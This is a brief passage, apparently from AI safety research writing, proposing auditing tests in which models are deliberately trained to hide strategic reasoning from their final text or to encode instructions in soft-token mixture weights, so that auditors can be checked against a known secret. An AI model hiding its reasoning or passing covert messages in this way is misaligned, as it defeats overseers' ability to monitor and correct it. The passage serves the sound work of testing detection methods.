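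The most direct way to test whether auditors can succeed would be to give them a model with a secret its developers already know. Engels and colleagues suggest training DiffusionGemma to reason strategically between rounds and keep that reasoning out of its final text. Developers could similarly reward a soft-token model for passing instructions through its mixture weights, then give auditors the complete log without telling them the code.
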